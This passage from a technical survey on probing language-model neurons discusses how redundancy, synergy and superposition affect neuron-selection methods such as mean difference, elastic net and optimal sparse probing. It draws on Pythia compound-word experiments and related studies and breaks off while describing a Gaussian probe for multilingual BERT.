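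The results were different with 4 to 256 neurons. They compared each top-ranked set with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons from each layer. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and at every size, with the largest margins for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions, selection helped with sets of up to 64 neurons for Mistral and up to 128 for Llama, but at no size for Qwen. They report that Vankadaru and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in medical language models, where a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal.

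### What the smallest set leaves out

A method that searches for the smallest sufficient set of neurons includes only one copy of each redundant neuron. This keeps duplicates off the list, but removing the information from a model requires identifying every copy.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method. They write that sparse probing, because it seeks the sparsest classifier, may miss important neurons that are redundant within the probing dataset, and that finding them all requires iterative pruning. The simplest version finds the best k neurons, removes them from the candidates, trains a new probe on the rest, and repeats until the remaining neurons no longer predict the label. Neurons that are redundant within the probing dataset can still differ elsewhere. For example, a neuron for French and a neuron for accented letters would look redundant if the only other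 language in the dataset were English.

Iterative pruning has two problems of its own. If information is as diffuse as in Nanda and colleagues' image models, the remaining neurons may keep predicting the label until most of the layer is gone, so the researcher has to choose when to stop. The procedure can also lose synergy. If an early round removes an informative neuron but leaves the suppressor neuron that cancels its noise, later rounds will never select the suppressor, because it is useless without the informative neuron.

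### L1 regularization and elastic net

Researchers who rank neurons by a probe's weights face the same choice between one copy and all of them, and the penalty used in training largely settles it. Training usually adds a cost for large weights to the classifier's error. An L1 penalty, used in the method known as the lasso, charges for the sum of the absolute weights and pushes many weights to exactly zero. An L2 penalty charges for the sum of the squared weights. Elastic net uses both:

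loss = error + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²

If two identical neurons have weights a and b, only the sum of those weights affects the probe's output. When a + b = 1, the L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 0 or ½ and ½, but the L2 penalty is 1 for the uneven split and ½ for the even one. Adding any amount of L2 therefore makes the even split the only best solution, while L1 alone does not favor either split. If the neurons are nearly identical, small chance variations in the data can determine which one the lasso keeps.

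Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved this and extended it to variables that are merely similar. For linear regression with standardized variables, if two weights have the same sign and the variables correlate at ρ, the weights differ by at most

(Σ|y| / λ₂) · √(2(1 − ρ))

where y is the centred outcome. The limit shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1, so strongly correlated variables enter or leave the model together. Their motivating case was genes in a shared biological pathway, where a researcher wants to find the whole group.

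Dalvi and colleagues chose elastic net in their 2018 paper because they expected some properties to rest on single neurons and others on groups, and wanted to find both. They used small penalties, setting λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001. A probe for English parts of speech scored 93.4% with these penalties and 94.0% without any. Zou and Hastie's limit is very loose when λ₂ is this small, so it gives little assurance that noisy copies received similar weights.

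Raising λ₂ strengthens the grouping but brings back the original problem. Zou and Hastie show that as λ₂ grows without limit, elastic net becomes a univariate ranking, which scores each variable by its own relation to the outcome and ignores how the variables depend on each other. Sharing weight also moves copies down a list ordered by weight. If five identical neurons share a total weight of 1, each gets 0.2 and ranks below a lone neuron with a weight of 0.3.

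A common check on such rankings can miss redundant neurons. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) chooses its L1 and L2 penalties partly by how much better a trained classifier performs with only its top neurons than with only its bottom ones. If the L1 penalty has given a redundant neuron zero weight, that neuron contributes nothing to the classifier and so looks useless, even though it carries the same information as a top neuron. Detecting that information requires retraining a classifier on the bottom neurons.

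### Deleting a top-ranked neuron

Redundancy also affects experiments that delete a neuron to test whether the model depends on it. If ten copies of a neuron contribute equally to the next layer, deleting one removes only a tenth of the signal. When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero, the model's prediction loss on French text rose by 8% in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons and the smaller one about 12,000, so many more neurons in the larger model could carry the same information.

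A rival explanation is that the network never used the neuron. A probe can show that a label is predictable from an activation without showing that later layers use it. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) examined this in four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). Probes pick out highly selective units, which respond much more to some classes than to others, but deleting these units does little or no damage. The study therefore deleted whole groups of units from different regions of activation space. The units that probes identified as important overlapped only weakly with those whose deletion did harm. A combination of selectivity and average activity predicted the damage better.

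Redundancy alone does not easily explain that result, since deleting a group should remove many copies at once, but it may contribute if some copies fell outside the deleted group. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives more direct evidence that a model can leave decodable information unused. It studied image models trained to count objects, copying activations from one image's run into another's and checking whether the predicted count changed. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but those activations had little influence on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the activations strongly influenced the answer, but the probe read the count from them poorly.

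Deleting all the carriers of a feature together would help distinguish the two explanations. The model's answers should get worse if it relies on the redundant group and stay the same if it never used the group. A researcher would first have to find all the carriers, using something like iterative pruning.

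## The phrase "social security" spread over several neurons in Pythia

Two neurons can both fire whenever a feature is present but respond differently to nearly everything else. They are then not redundant, and a probe that reads both detects the feature much better than a probe that reads only one. Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like an example in the early layers of Pythia, where several neurons fire on the phrase "social security" and each also fires on many other phrases.

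### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as dice and poetry. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons is not polysemantic, because those have a shared meaning, although Gurnee and colleagues concede that the line between related and unrelated is subjective. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. If a layer reacts to many more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one, so superposition implies polysemantic neurons. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, because a layer with exactly as many features as neurons could store each feature along a direction that spans several neurons, and every neuron would then respond to a mixture of features.

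In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues show how many features can fit into two dimensions. They place n features at equal angles around a circle of radius α and assume that only one is present at a time. To check for feature j when feature i is present, one projects onto direction j, adds a negative bias b and replaces any negative result with zero:

readout = max(0, α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b)

With five features, α² = 1.45 and b = −0.45 give a readout of 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the other four. Fitting a hundred features requires raising α² to about 507 and lowering b to about −506. The code fails when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 of the five are both present, their readouts are both 0, while the readout for feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.45.

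Superposition therefore suits features that rarely or never coincide, and two-word phrases are an extreme case. A token can complete only one pair, so "social security" and "prime factors" never end at the same token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows 2.5 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron.

The construction predicts large input weights and strongly negative biases wherever superposition is heavy. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of Pythia's layers. They treat it as only suggestive, because the construction describes how a network could store features it has already computed, and something else might produce the same weights.

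### Probing for 21 phrases

Pythia receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something different from its parts. The early layers plausibly merge such tokens into larger units. To look for neurons that do this, Gurnee and colleagues took the thousand most common two-word sequences in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained. They dropped pairs in which one word made the other too easy to predict, then chose by hand 21 whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, including "credit card", "living room" and "side effects".

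The dataset for each phrase contained 2,000 short sequences ending with that phrase. It also contained 8,000 negatives, of which 4,000 ended with the first word followed by a different word and 4,000 ended with the second word preceded by a different word. For "social security", the negatives would include endings such as "social media" and "national security". The probe read only the activations at the last token. A neuron that responded to every "security" would fire on half the negatives, so a neuron can do well only by responding to the combination.

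Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues recorded the same neurons on much wider text, they fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model fires on "factors" after "prime", but also on "Coven" after "International", as in "International Covenant". The common check of reading the passages that activate a neuron most would have suggested yet another meaning, because 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens of text were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

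*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* extended the test to 1,500 phrases and newer models. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, a probe on one neuron rated a random positive example above a random negative one 85% to 89% of the time, depending on the layer, and a probe on eight neurons did so at least 98% of the time. Yet the passage that most activated the chosen neuron contained the phrase for none of the 1,500 phrases in Gemma 3 4B and only 0.6% of them in Qwen 3 4B.

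The study repeated this check on transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using a longer list of mostly inactive features. With Gemma's transcoder, 75.6% of phrases appeared in their top passage, and 21.7% did with Qwen's. The rate was 20.1% for the neurons of Gemma 4 26B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small feed-forward blocks. Those blocks contain about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 4 26B's higher rate may therefore mean that a layer with more neurons can dedicate some of them to single phrases, but the models also differ in other ways.

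### The sum of three neurons

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the activations of three neurons from one layer for "social security". Each neuron fires more strongly on the phrase than on pairs containing only one of its words, but even more strongly on some other text. When they added the three activations, the totals for "social security" were almost completely separate from those for every other token combination they observed. An unrelated phrase that strongly activates one of the neurons usually activates the other two only weakly, so its total stays low. The paper gives similar plots for all 21 phrases, using layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

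Each layer of that model has 8,192 neurons, which form about 92 billion groups of three. Most of these groups could not serve as separate codes, because groups that share neurons interfere with each other, but with so many groups, a layer might still distinguish far more phrases than it has neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether individual neurons have a special role in representing the phrases or whether the phrases lie along arbitrary directions in the layer. They multiplied the activations by random matrices, which turns each coordinate into a random mixture of neurons. Single neurons predicted the phrases better than single mixed coordinates did, which supports the idea that the model builds its phrase codes out of neurons. This result does not prove that the layer holds more features than neurons. For that, they rely on a general argument, for example that GPT-3 probably recognizes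 more people's names than it has neurons (roughly five million).

### Two informative neurons and a copy

To see how a univariate ranking treats such a code, suppose a feature occurs in 1% of inputs. Neuron N1 fires on the feature and on another 5% of all inputs. N1′ is an exact copy of N1. N2 fires on the feature and on a different 6% of all inputs.

Before any neuron is read, the uncertainty about the feature is 0.0808 bits. If N1 is off, the feature is certainly absent. If N1 is on, which happens 6% of the time, the feature is present in one case out of six, and 0.650 bits of uncertainty remain. N1's score is therefore

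0.0808 − 0.06 × 0.650 = 0.0418 bits

The table gives the results for the other neurons and for two pairs. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that contain the feature. A pair flags an input only when both neurons fire.

| Neurons | Inputs flagged | Precision | Information about the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 6% | 1/6 | 0.042 bits |
| N1′ | 6% | 1/6 | 0.042 bits |
| N2 | 7% | 1/7 | 0.039 bits |
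| N1 and N1′ | 6% | 1/6 | 0.042 bits |
| N1 and N2 | 1% | 1 | 0.081 bits |

A top-2 list contains N1 and its copy, which together are no more useful than N1 alone. Replacing the copy with the lower-ranked N2 nearly doubles the information and removes every false alarm. Ranking by mean difference leads to the same mistake, since the three neurons score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94.

Unlike in the exclusive-or case, every useful neuron here has a noticeable score, and a linear probe can simply add N1 and N2 and set its threshold between 1 and 2. There is also no net synergy, since N2 adds 0.039 bits once N1 is known, almost exactly its own score. The ranking finds the right candidates but fails to choose the right combination of them. Greedy forward selection would choose correctly at its second step, and mRMR and partial information decomposition also account for overlap between neurons.

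In real neurons, some false positives would overlap by chance. If N1 and N2 fired independently on inputs without the feature, the pair's precision would be 77%. Adding a third neuron that fired on the feature and on an independent 5% of all inputs would raise the precision to 98%. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues' example uses three neurons.

As with the neurons for French and for accented letters, whether N1 and N2 look redundant depends on the negative examples. In the compound-word datasets, every negative contains one of the phrase's two words. Suppose N1 and N2 never fire on such inputs, because their false alarms all come from other phrases. With 20% positive examples, each neuron would then carry the full 0.72 bits about the label, and N2 would add nothing to N1. N2 would be as redundant as the exact copy, and scoring pairs would give no more reason to select it than a univariate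 ranking does.

### Superposition or composition

Gurnee and colleagues warn that when one neuron predicts a feature poorly and several predict it well, the cause can be composition rather than superposition. In composition, the feature is a union or intersection of simpler features that each have their own neuron.

Their example of a union is "athlete". They found separate neurons for the names of players of different sports, such as baseball and basketball, which identify athletes in general only when taken together. Their example of an intersection is "living female soccer player". A model could represent this with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. The three together would predict the combined feature well, but each would predict it poorly on its own, even though none of them is polysemantic.

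Recording which neurons fire together distinguishes the union from superposition. In a union, each athlete should activate only the neuron for their sport, whereas neurons that share a superposed code should all fire whenever the feature is present. The test cannot rule out an intersection, because a living female soccer player also activates all three neurons.

| Arrangement | One neuron alone | Neurons active on each positive example | What else each neuron fires on |
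|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | misses few positives, many false alarms | all of them | unrelated features |
| Union | misses many positives, few false alarms | usually one | little else |
| Intersection | misses few positives, many false alarms | all of them | one broader, related feature |

The types of error provide similarly limited evidence. All of Gurnee and colleagues' compound-word neurons had higher recall (the share of positives they detect) than precision. This is evidence against a union, but either of the other two arrangements would produce it.

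To distinguish superposition from an ordinary intersection, a researcher has to examine what each neuron responds to when the feature is absent. In the example above, N1's other 5% of inputs might all concern one broad topic and N2's other 6% another. The feature would then be an ordinary intersection, but every score in the table would stay the same. The compound-word neurons look like superposition because their other triggers have so little in common.

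Such judgements are easy to get wrong. When Gurnee and colleagues examined their athlete neurons on more text, most responded to a sport in general, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared neuron activations across pairs of contexts in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, and found more overlap when the contexts shared a word form than when they shared a meaning. A neuron that fires on both "social security" and "national security" may therefore be responding only to "security". Gurnee and colleagues' negative examples guard against this mistake.

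Their attempt to find a neuron for falsehood shows that a large k proves little. They used CounterFact, a dataset of true and false completions of factual statements, and expected that a neuron might mark the false ones. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about k = 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer.

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting some pattern of confusion caused by an unexpected completion, although that result could also mean that falsehood is in superposition across a thousand neurons. A probe that combines many weak clues would improve steadily in the same way, even if the model had no representation of falsehood. Accuracy may have stopped rising at 1,024 neurons only because no candidates were left, since they report shortlisting the top 1,024 neurons by mean difference in all their experiments.

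### Sparse circuits in the neuron basis

Because of superposition, many researchers stopped using neurons as units of analysis and turned to learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this was premature. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits (small sets of units that account for a behaviour) for subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do".

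They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the model's preference for the right verb form, and kept the neurons with the highest scores. They then fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and checked whether the preference remained. In the reverse test, they fixed the selected neurons instead and checked whether the preference disappeared. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers were enough to come close to a perfect result on both tests. A circuit built from sparse autoencoder features needs about the same number of units.

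Part of the improvement came from measuring neurons just after the nonlinearity, as Gurnee and colleagues had done. Earlier circuit studies had used each feed-forward block's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons. Using that output made the circuits about 100 times larger.

Arora and colleagues also traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

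These results weaken the practical case against analysing neurons directly, since a researcher can trace some behaviours through a few hundred of them without first training another network to replace them. The results do not rule out polysemanticity, because circuit size measures how many neurons a task needs, not how many features each neuron serves. N1 and N2 would make a perfect two-neuron circuit for their feature, although each fires mostly on other things. A set of short sentences about athletes and managers would rarely reveal those other things, just as the compound-word negatives did not.

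Sparse circuits also don't solve the problem of choosing which neurons to consider together. Unlike a univariate score, Arora and colleagues' score depends on the rest of the network, but they still rank neurons one by one and keep the top k.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, examined how neurons within one group combine. They studied six neurons, one in each of six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that make the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved from normal, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes:

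| Neurons of the six left on | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest one (in layer 14) | 0.68 |
| The strongest one and one in layer 5 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

Two neurons thus produce nearly all of the group's effect, and removing any one neuron, even the strongest, makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Other groups depend more on individual neurons. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

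To measure how common such small groups are, they collected thousands of them, each with at most 128 neurons. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one of these groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The remaining prompts may rely on larger sets of neurons or on small groups that the search missed.

Researchers disagree about how polysemantic neurons are. Nick Cammarata, whose 2026 essay Shilov and colleagues cite as a motivation for their work, proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalizing across related patterns. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a language model judge had to match passages to the unit that had fired on them. It did about as well for neurons as for transcoder features when it saw only each unit's strongest activations, but clearly worse for neurons when the passages covered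 the whole range of activation strengths. The study also found that when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons are active in layer 22 and there is no dedicated neuron for the colour, while transcoder features that combine two to four neurons respond only to red.

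## A comparison of neuron selection methods on the Pythia models

Constructed examples show that ranking neurons one at a time can fail, but they don't show how much accuracy this loses on real models. Gurnee and colleagues measured the loss by running six selection methods on the same models and features. Mean difference, which needs the least computation apart from random choice, came within two percentage points of the best method. This is the main evidence that univariate ranking is good enough in practice, although the experiment excluded most of the neurons for which such a ranking should fail.

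### Six methods on over 100 features

The experiment covered seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and over 100 yes-or-no features. These included human and programming languages, parts of speech, LaTeX markup, compound words and facts about people. For each feature, layer and method, Gurnee and colleagues selected one to eight neurons, trained a probe on them and tested it on held-out text.

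They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Labelling every example positive gives an F1 of 0.33 for a feature present in a fifth of the examples. The table shows each method's F1 in its best layer, averaged over features and models.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
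| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Mean difference, the F-statistic and mutual information are univariate. The F-statistic is a rescaled form of Fisher's criterion and, for a binary label, ranks neurons in the same order as absolute correlation. The F-statistic's results match those of mean difference almost exactly, so accounting for each neuron's spread made no practical difference here.

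### How the joint methods choose

The last two methods in the table choose neurons jointly, so whether a neuron is selected depends on which other neurons are available. L1 logistic regression trains one probe on all the candidates and keeps the k neurons with the largest weights. Its L1 penalty tends to drop near-copies.

Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set directly. It looks for weights w and an intercept b that minimize

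Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + λ Σ w²

while allowing at most k weights to differ from zero. Here xᵢ holds the activations for example i, and yᵢ is +1 or −1. The first term penalizes examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The solver fits this classifier for one set of k neurons and derives from the fit a lower bound on the loss of every other set. It then tries the set with the lowest bound and uses the new fit to tighten the bounds. When no untried set can beat the best one found so far, the solver has proved that set optimal without fitting every alternative.

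Gurnee and colleagues introduced a third joint method, adaptive thresholding, for larger values of k. It trains an elastic-net probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with a smaller k each time. Retraining helps copies of a neuron that rank low because the probe splits one weight among them. If an early cut removes two of five copies with weights of 0.2 each, the remaining three can rise to about 0.33 each and overtake a lone neuron with a weight of 0.3.

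The comparison did not include adaptive thresholding, which was used separately to reduce the number of neurons, k, from 256 to 1 in each model. In those experiments, larger models represented programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons than smaller models did, while parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size.

### What joint selection gained

When k = 1, there is no combination of neurons to choose. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, therefore saves computing time by training a separate logistic regression on each neuron and keeping the best fit, which is equivalent to running an optimal solver. Accordingly, optimal sparse probing had no advantage over mean difference at k = 1 on the Pythia models. L1 regression did 1.4 points worse, probably because it can split weight between an excellent detector and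 its near-copies, ranking that detector below a weaker one.

L1 regression overtook mean difference at k = 3, and by k = 8 the two joint methods led the univariate ones by 1.2 to 2.0 points. The lead looks larger when counted in neurons, since mean difference needed eight to reach 0.890, while L1 regression reached 0.890 and optimal sparse probing 0.891 with five. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because near-copies of higher-ranked neurons take up places in a univariate ranking.

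Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, found something similar for sparse autoencoder features. They ranked features by their individual F1 scores and counted a concept as present only when all the selected features were active. On small synthetic datasets, where they could try every combination, the ranking came very close to the best possible F1 but needed more features. On real images and reviews, the ranking needed the fewest features for one type of autoencoder, while sparse regression needed the fewest for the other.

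Someone who only wants to detect a feature therefore loses little by ranking neurons. Mean difference took about a twenty-seventh as long as L1 regression, and one or two extra points of F1 may not justify the wait.

### The shortlist

Before running any method, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences for each feature and layer, because mutual information and the joint methods take a lot of compute to run on hundreds of features and on layers with more than 10,000 neurons. For optimal sparse probing, they kept only the top 50 and stopped the search after 60 seconds. There are about 537 million possible sets of eight neurons among 50, and about 29 quintillion among 1,024.

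The shortlist of 1,024 neurons kept half of a layer in the smallest model, which has 2,048 neurons per layer, but only 6% in the largest, which has 16,384. A suppressor neuron, whose expected mean difference is zero, would have had to outrank 15,360 others in the largest model to make the shortlist. The univariate score had therefore removed most neurons with no individual signal before the joint methods started.

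The final probe was linear, so exclusive-or pairs could not have helped even if both neurons had been shortlisted. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how much redundancy among neurons that already score well hurts performance, and provides little evidence about the effect of missing synergy. A few suppressors with some signal of their own may have been shortlisted and contributed to the joint methods' lead, but the published averages do not separate this contribution from the benefit of avoiding redundant neurons.

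Gurnee and colleagues state that they applied the shortlist in all experiments, so the "random" neurons used as a baseline presumably came from the top 1,024 as well. Taking the best of up to 32 layers raises this baseline further, since a lucky draw in any one layer raises the score. The gap between mean difference and random choice, 26 points at k = 1 and 13.5 at k = 8, therefore probably understates how much better a top-ranked neuron is than an arbitrary neuron from the layer.

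Optimal sparse probing was not always optimal either. The search often hit the time limit for larger k, and any proof of optimality holds only for the chosen strength of the L2 penalty, which Gurnee and colleagues often had to set high to make the search finish sooner. From k = 6 onward, L1 regression scored slightly better. It chose from 1,024 candidates, while optimal sparse probing chose from a shortlist of 50 that may have left out some useful neurons. The time limit and the heavy penalty could also explain the difference.

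### What the averages can hide

An average gap of 1.6 points over 100 features could mean a loss of 1.6 points on every feature, or 16 points on ten of them and none on the rest. In the second case, a researcher studying one of those ten features would have good reason to avoid univariate ranking.

Using each method's best layer similarly hides losses. If a feature has a dedicated neuron in layer 8 and is spread over many neurons in layer 3, mean difference needs to succeed only in layer 8. Its score doesn't measure how well it would have done in layer 3, which matters to someone tracing how the model builds up the feature. Easy features also leave little room for improvement. For compound words in the early layers of Pythia 1B, even the fiftieth-best single neuron had a high F1, so almost any choice among the top candidates would have worked.

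### L1 selection without a shortlist

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used L1 selection to distinguish human writing from that of six language models. They ran it on all 9,216 coordinates from BERT's 12 layers, without filtering them first, and read the coordinates at the token that represents the whole text. For comparison, they listed every neuron that did well alone, meaning that a random machine-written text had a probability above 0.7 or below 0.3 of activating it more than a random human-written one.

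The reported overlap between the two lists is small, but much of this is because the lists differ in length. The last column below gives an estimate of the number of shared neurons, based on the reported average overlap scores.

| Source of the machine-written text | Neurons passing the single-neuron test | Neurons selected by L1 | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 491 | 74 | about 64 |
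| MPT | 784 | 61 | about 43 |
| LLaMA | 308 | 64 | about 45 |
| Mistral | 238 | 58 | about 38 |
| GPT-2 | 86 | 85 | about 15 |
| Cohere | 38 | 72 | about 17 |

For the first four sources, most of the neurons that L1 selected also did well alone, so L1 mainly selected a subset of the many neurons that were good individually. For GPT-2 and Cohere, at least three-quarters of the neurons it selected failed the single-neuron test. Averaging over all six sources would hide this difference.

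A neuron that fails this test may still be informative alone. For example, a neuron with a probability of 0.65 fails it but could still rank among the top 1,024. The result shows that L1 regression often chooses neurons with modest individual scores, but it does not show that the method finds pure suppressors.

Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that for the first four sources, L1 achieves equal or better accuracy with 4 to 13 times fewer neurons, while for Cohere the single-neuron test gives the shorter and better list. Their supporting accuracy figures are hard to interpret. They say they replaced all unselected neurons with their average activations, and report that this lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points for MPT with L1's 61 neurons. But figures elsewhere in the paper for the same test with 52 L1 neurons imply a loss of about 7.5 points. The smaller loss would make more sense if they had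 replaced the selected neurons instead, but then it would not show which list is better. A fairer test would retrain a probe on each method's list, with both lists the same length.

### The two-stage recommendation

Because such simple heuristics did so well, Gurnee and colleagues suggest using fast heuristics to find the relevant neurons and layers, then optimal methods to improve and verify the choice. They recommend mean difference alone when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for comparing many values of k, and optimal sparse probing when a researcher needs a formal guarantee.

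The second stage cannot restore a suppressor that the first has discarded, which is the weakness Guyon and Elisseeff warned about. An optimality proof for a shortlist of 50 does not cover the other 16,334 neurons in a layer of the largest model. The procedure can correct the ranking's redundancy if the shortlist is long enough to include each distinct signal, but it still misses synergy because the ranking scores each neuron alone.

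A common test of sparse autoencoders now relies on the same assumption. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders using the SAEBench benchmark suite, which picks the k features with the largest mean differences for each concept and trains a linear probe on them. If an autoencoder splits a concept into features that are useful mainly in combination, this test may give it a lower score than a probe on jointly selected features would.

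### A replication with correlated concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the comparison with concepts that could be correlated. They generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They could make two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often in training while keeping all concepts uncorrelated in the test set. They then compared mean difference with L1 logistic regression on Pythia-70M, scoring each probe by the correlation between its output and the correct label.

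L1 regression did better than mean difference at low k, but mean difference generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. This reverses the pattern in the 2023 benchmark, where mean difference led at k = 1 and k = 2 and L1 regression led from k = 3 on.

The correlated concepts may explain L1's early lead. Suppose science and positive sentiment are equally common yes-or-no concepts that correlate at 0.9 in the training data. A neuron that responds only to positive sentiment then has a mean difference for science that is 90% as large as its mean difference for sentiment. It could easily outrank a weaker neuron that responds to science, yet be useless on the test set. L1 regression fits both neurons at once, so it can give the weight to the science neuron. As k grows, the top k neurons by mean difference are likely to include the science neuron too, and retraining the probe on them can correct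 much of the initial mistake.

That would explain why mean difference catches up, but not why it moves ahead. An L1 penalty may leave only a limited number of neurons with sizeable weights, in which case the order of the rest would carry little information. This number depends heavily on the penalty's strength. In Blicharz and Grunwald's data for GPT-4, the strongest penalty they tried left 18 neurons with nonzero weights, while one 50 times weaker left 283. L1 regression also tends to leave out noisy copies, which a larger probe could average. If either explanation is right, the crossover point should move when the penalty changes.

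The studies also differ in what they measured and which candidates they used. At k = 1, the replication's score is the selected neuron's correlation with the label, so a neuron with a large mean difference but a wide spread scores poorly. F1 depends only on which side of a threshold each example falls on. Mueller and colleagues fitted the L1 probe to the full activation vector instead of a shortlist. They refer to "neurons" when describing the comparison, but state elsewhere that their k-sparse probes used sparse autoencoder features, which need not be redundant in the same way.

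The replication covers four concepts and one small model, so it does not outweigh a benchmark with over 100 features and seven models. Still, its results make it unsafe to assume that joint selection always improves relative to univariate ranking as k increases.

### An experiment without the shortlist

Running each joint method twice on the same layer, once on the top 1,024 neurons by mean difference and once on all of them, would directly measure how the shortlist affects held-out F1. L1 regression on a full layer is feasible, since Blicharz and Grunwald fitted it to 9,216 coordinates many times in a study that took seven to eight hours in total on a laptop. An exact search of the full layer is infeasible because 16,384 neurons form about 10²⁹ sets of eight.

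A joint method that needs less computation could rescore every neuron after each choice by how well it predicts the remaining error. This would find the suppressor B in the earlier example, where A = Y + N and B = N. After a linear regression of the label Y on A, the remaining error correlates with B at −0.71. An exact copy of A would have a correlation of 0 with that error, so rescoring would also address redundancy.

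To detect exclusive-or pairs, the experiment would also need a nonlinear final probe and a way to score pairs. The smallest Pythia model has about 2.1 million neuron pairs per layer, few enough to test them all, while the largest has 134 million.

Searching more candidates also produces more accidental fits, especially on datasets of a few thousand examples. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how large a gain arises by chance. The experimenter should also add an artificial suppressor pair to the activations. If a method failed to find this pair, its failure to find natural ones would be only weak evidence that they are absent.

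The paper should report the results for each feature and layer, with the mean difference of every selected neuron. If F1 rose without the shortlist, the mean differences would show whether the gain came from neurons that individually score near zero. If F1 did not rise, even though the method had found the planted pairs, the paper would have much better evidence that linear probes lose little by starting from a univariate ranking.

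## Choosing neurons jointly in multilingual BERT

Greedy forward selection can choose neurons jointly from a whole layer, without a shortlist, but it normally requires training many classifiers. Choosing 50 of the 768 neurons in a BERT layer would require 768 classifiers for the first choice, 767 for the second and so on, or about 37,000 for one attribute in one language. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) replaced these with a single model. They used it to look for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in the last layer of multilingual BERT, across 36 languages.

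### The Gaussian probe

The model describes how activations are distributed for each value of an attribute, then works back from a word's activations to the most likely value. For English tense, the procedure is:

1. Collect the activation vectors of all past-tense words in the training data and fit a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution to them. This gives a mean for every neuron and a covariance matrix, which holds each neuron's variance and how each pair of neurons varies together. Do the same for present-tense words.
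2. To get the distribution for any subset of neurons, keep their means and their rows and columns of the covariance matrix, and drop the rest. For a normal distribution this is exact, so nothing has to be refitted.
3. Use Bayes' rule to turn the two distributions into a probability for each tense, allowing for how common each tense is.
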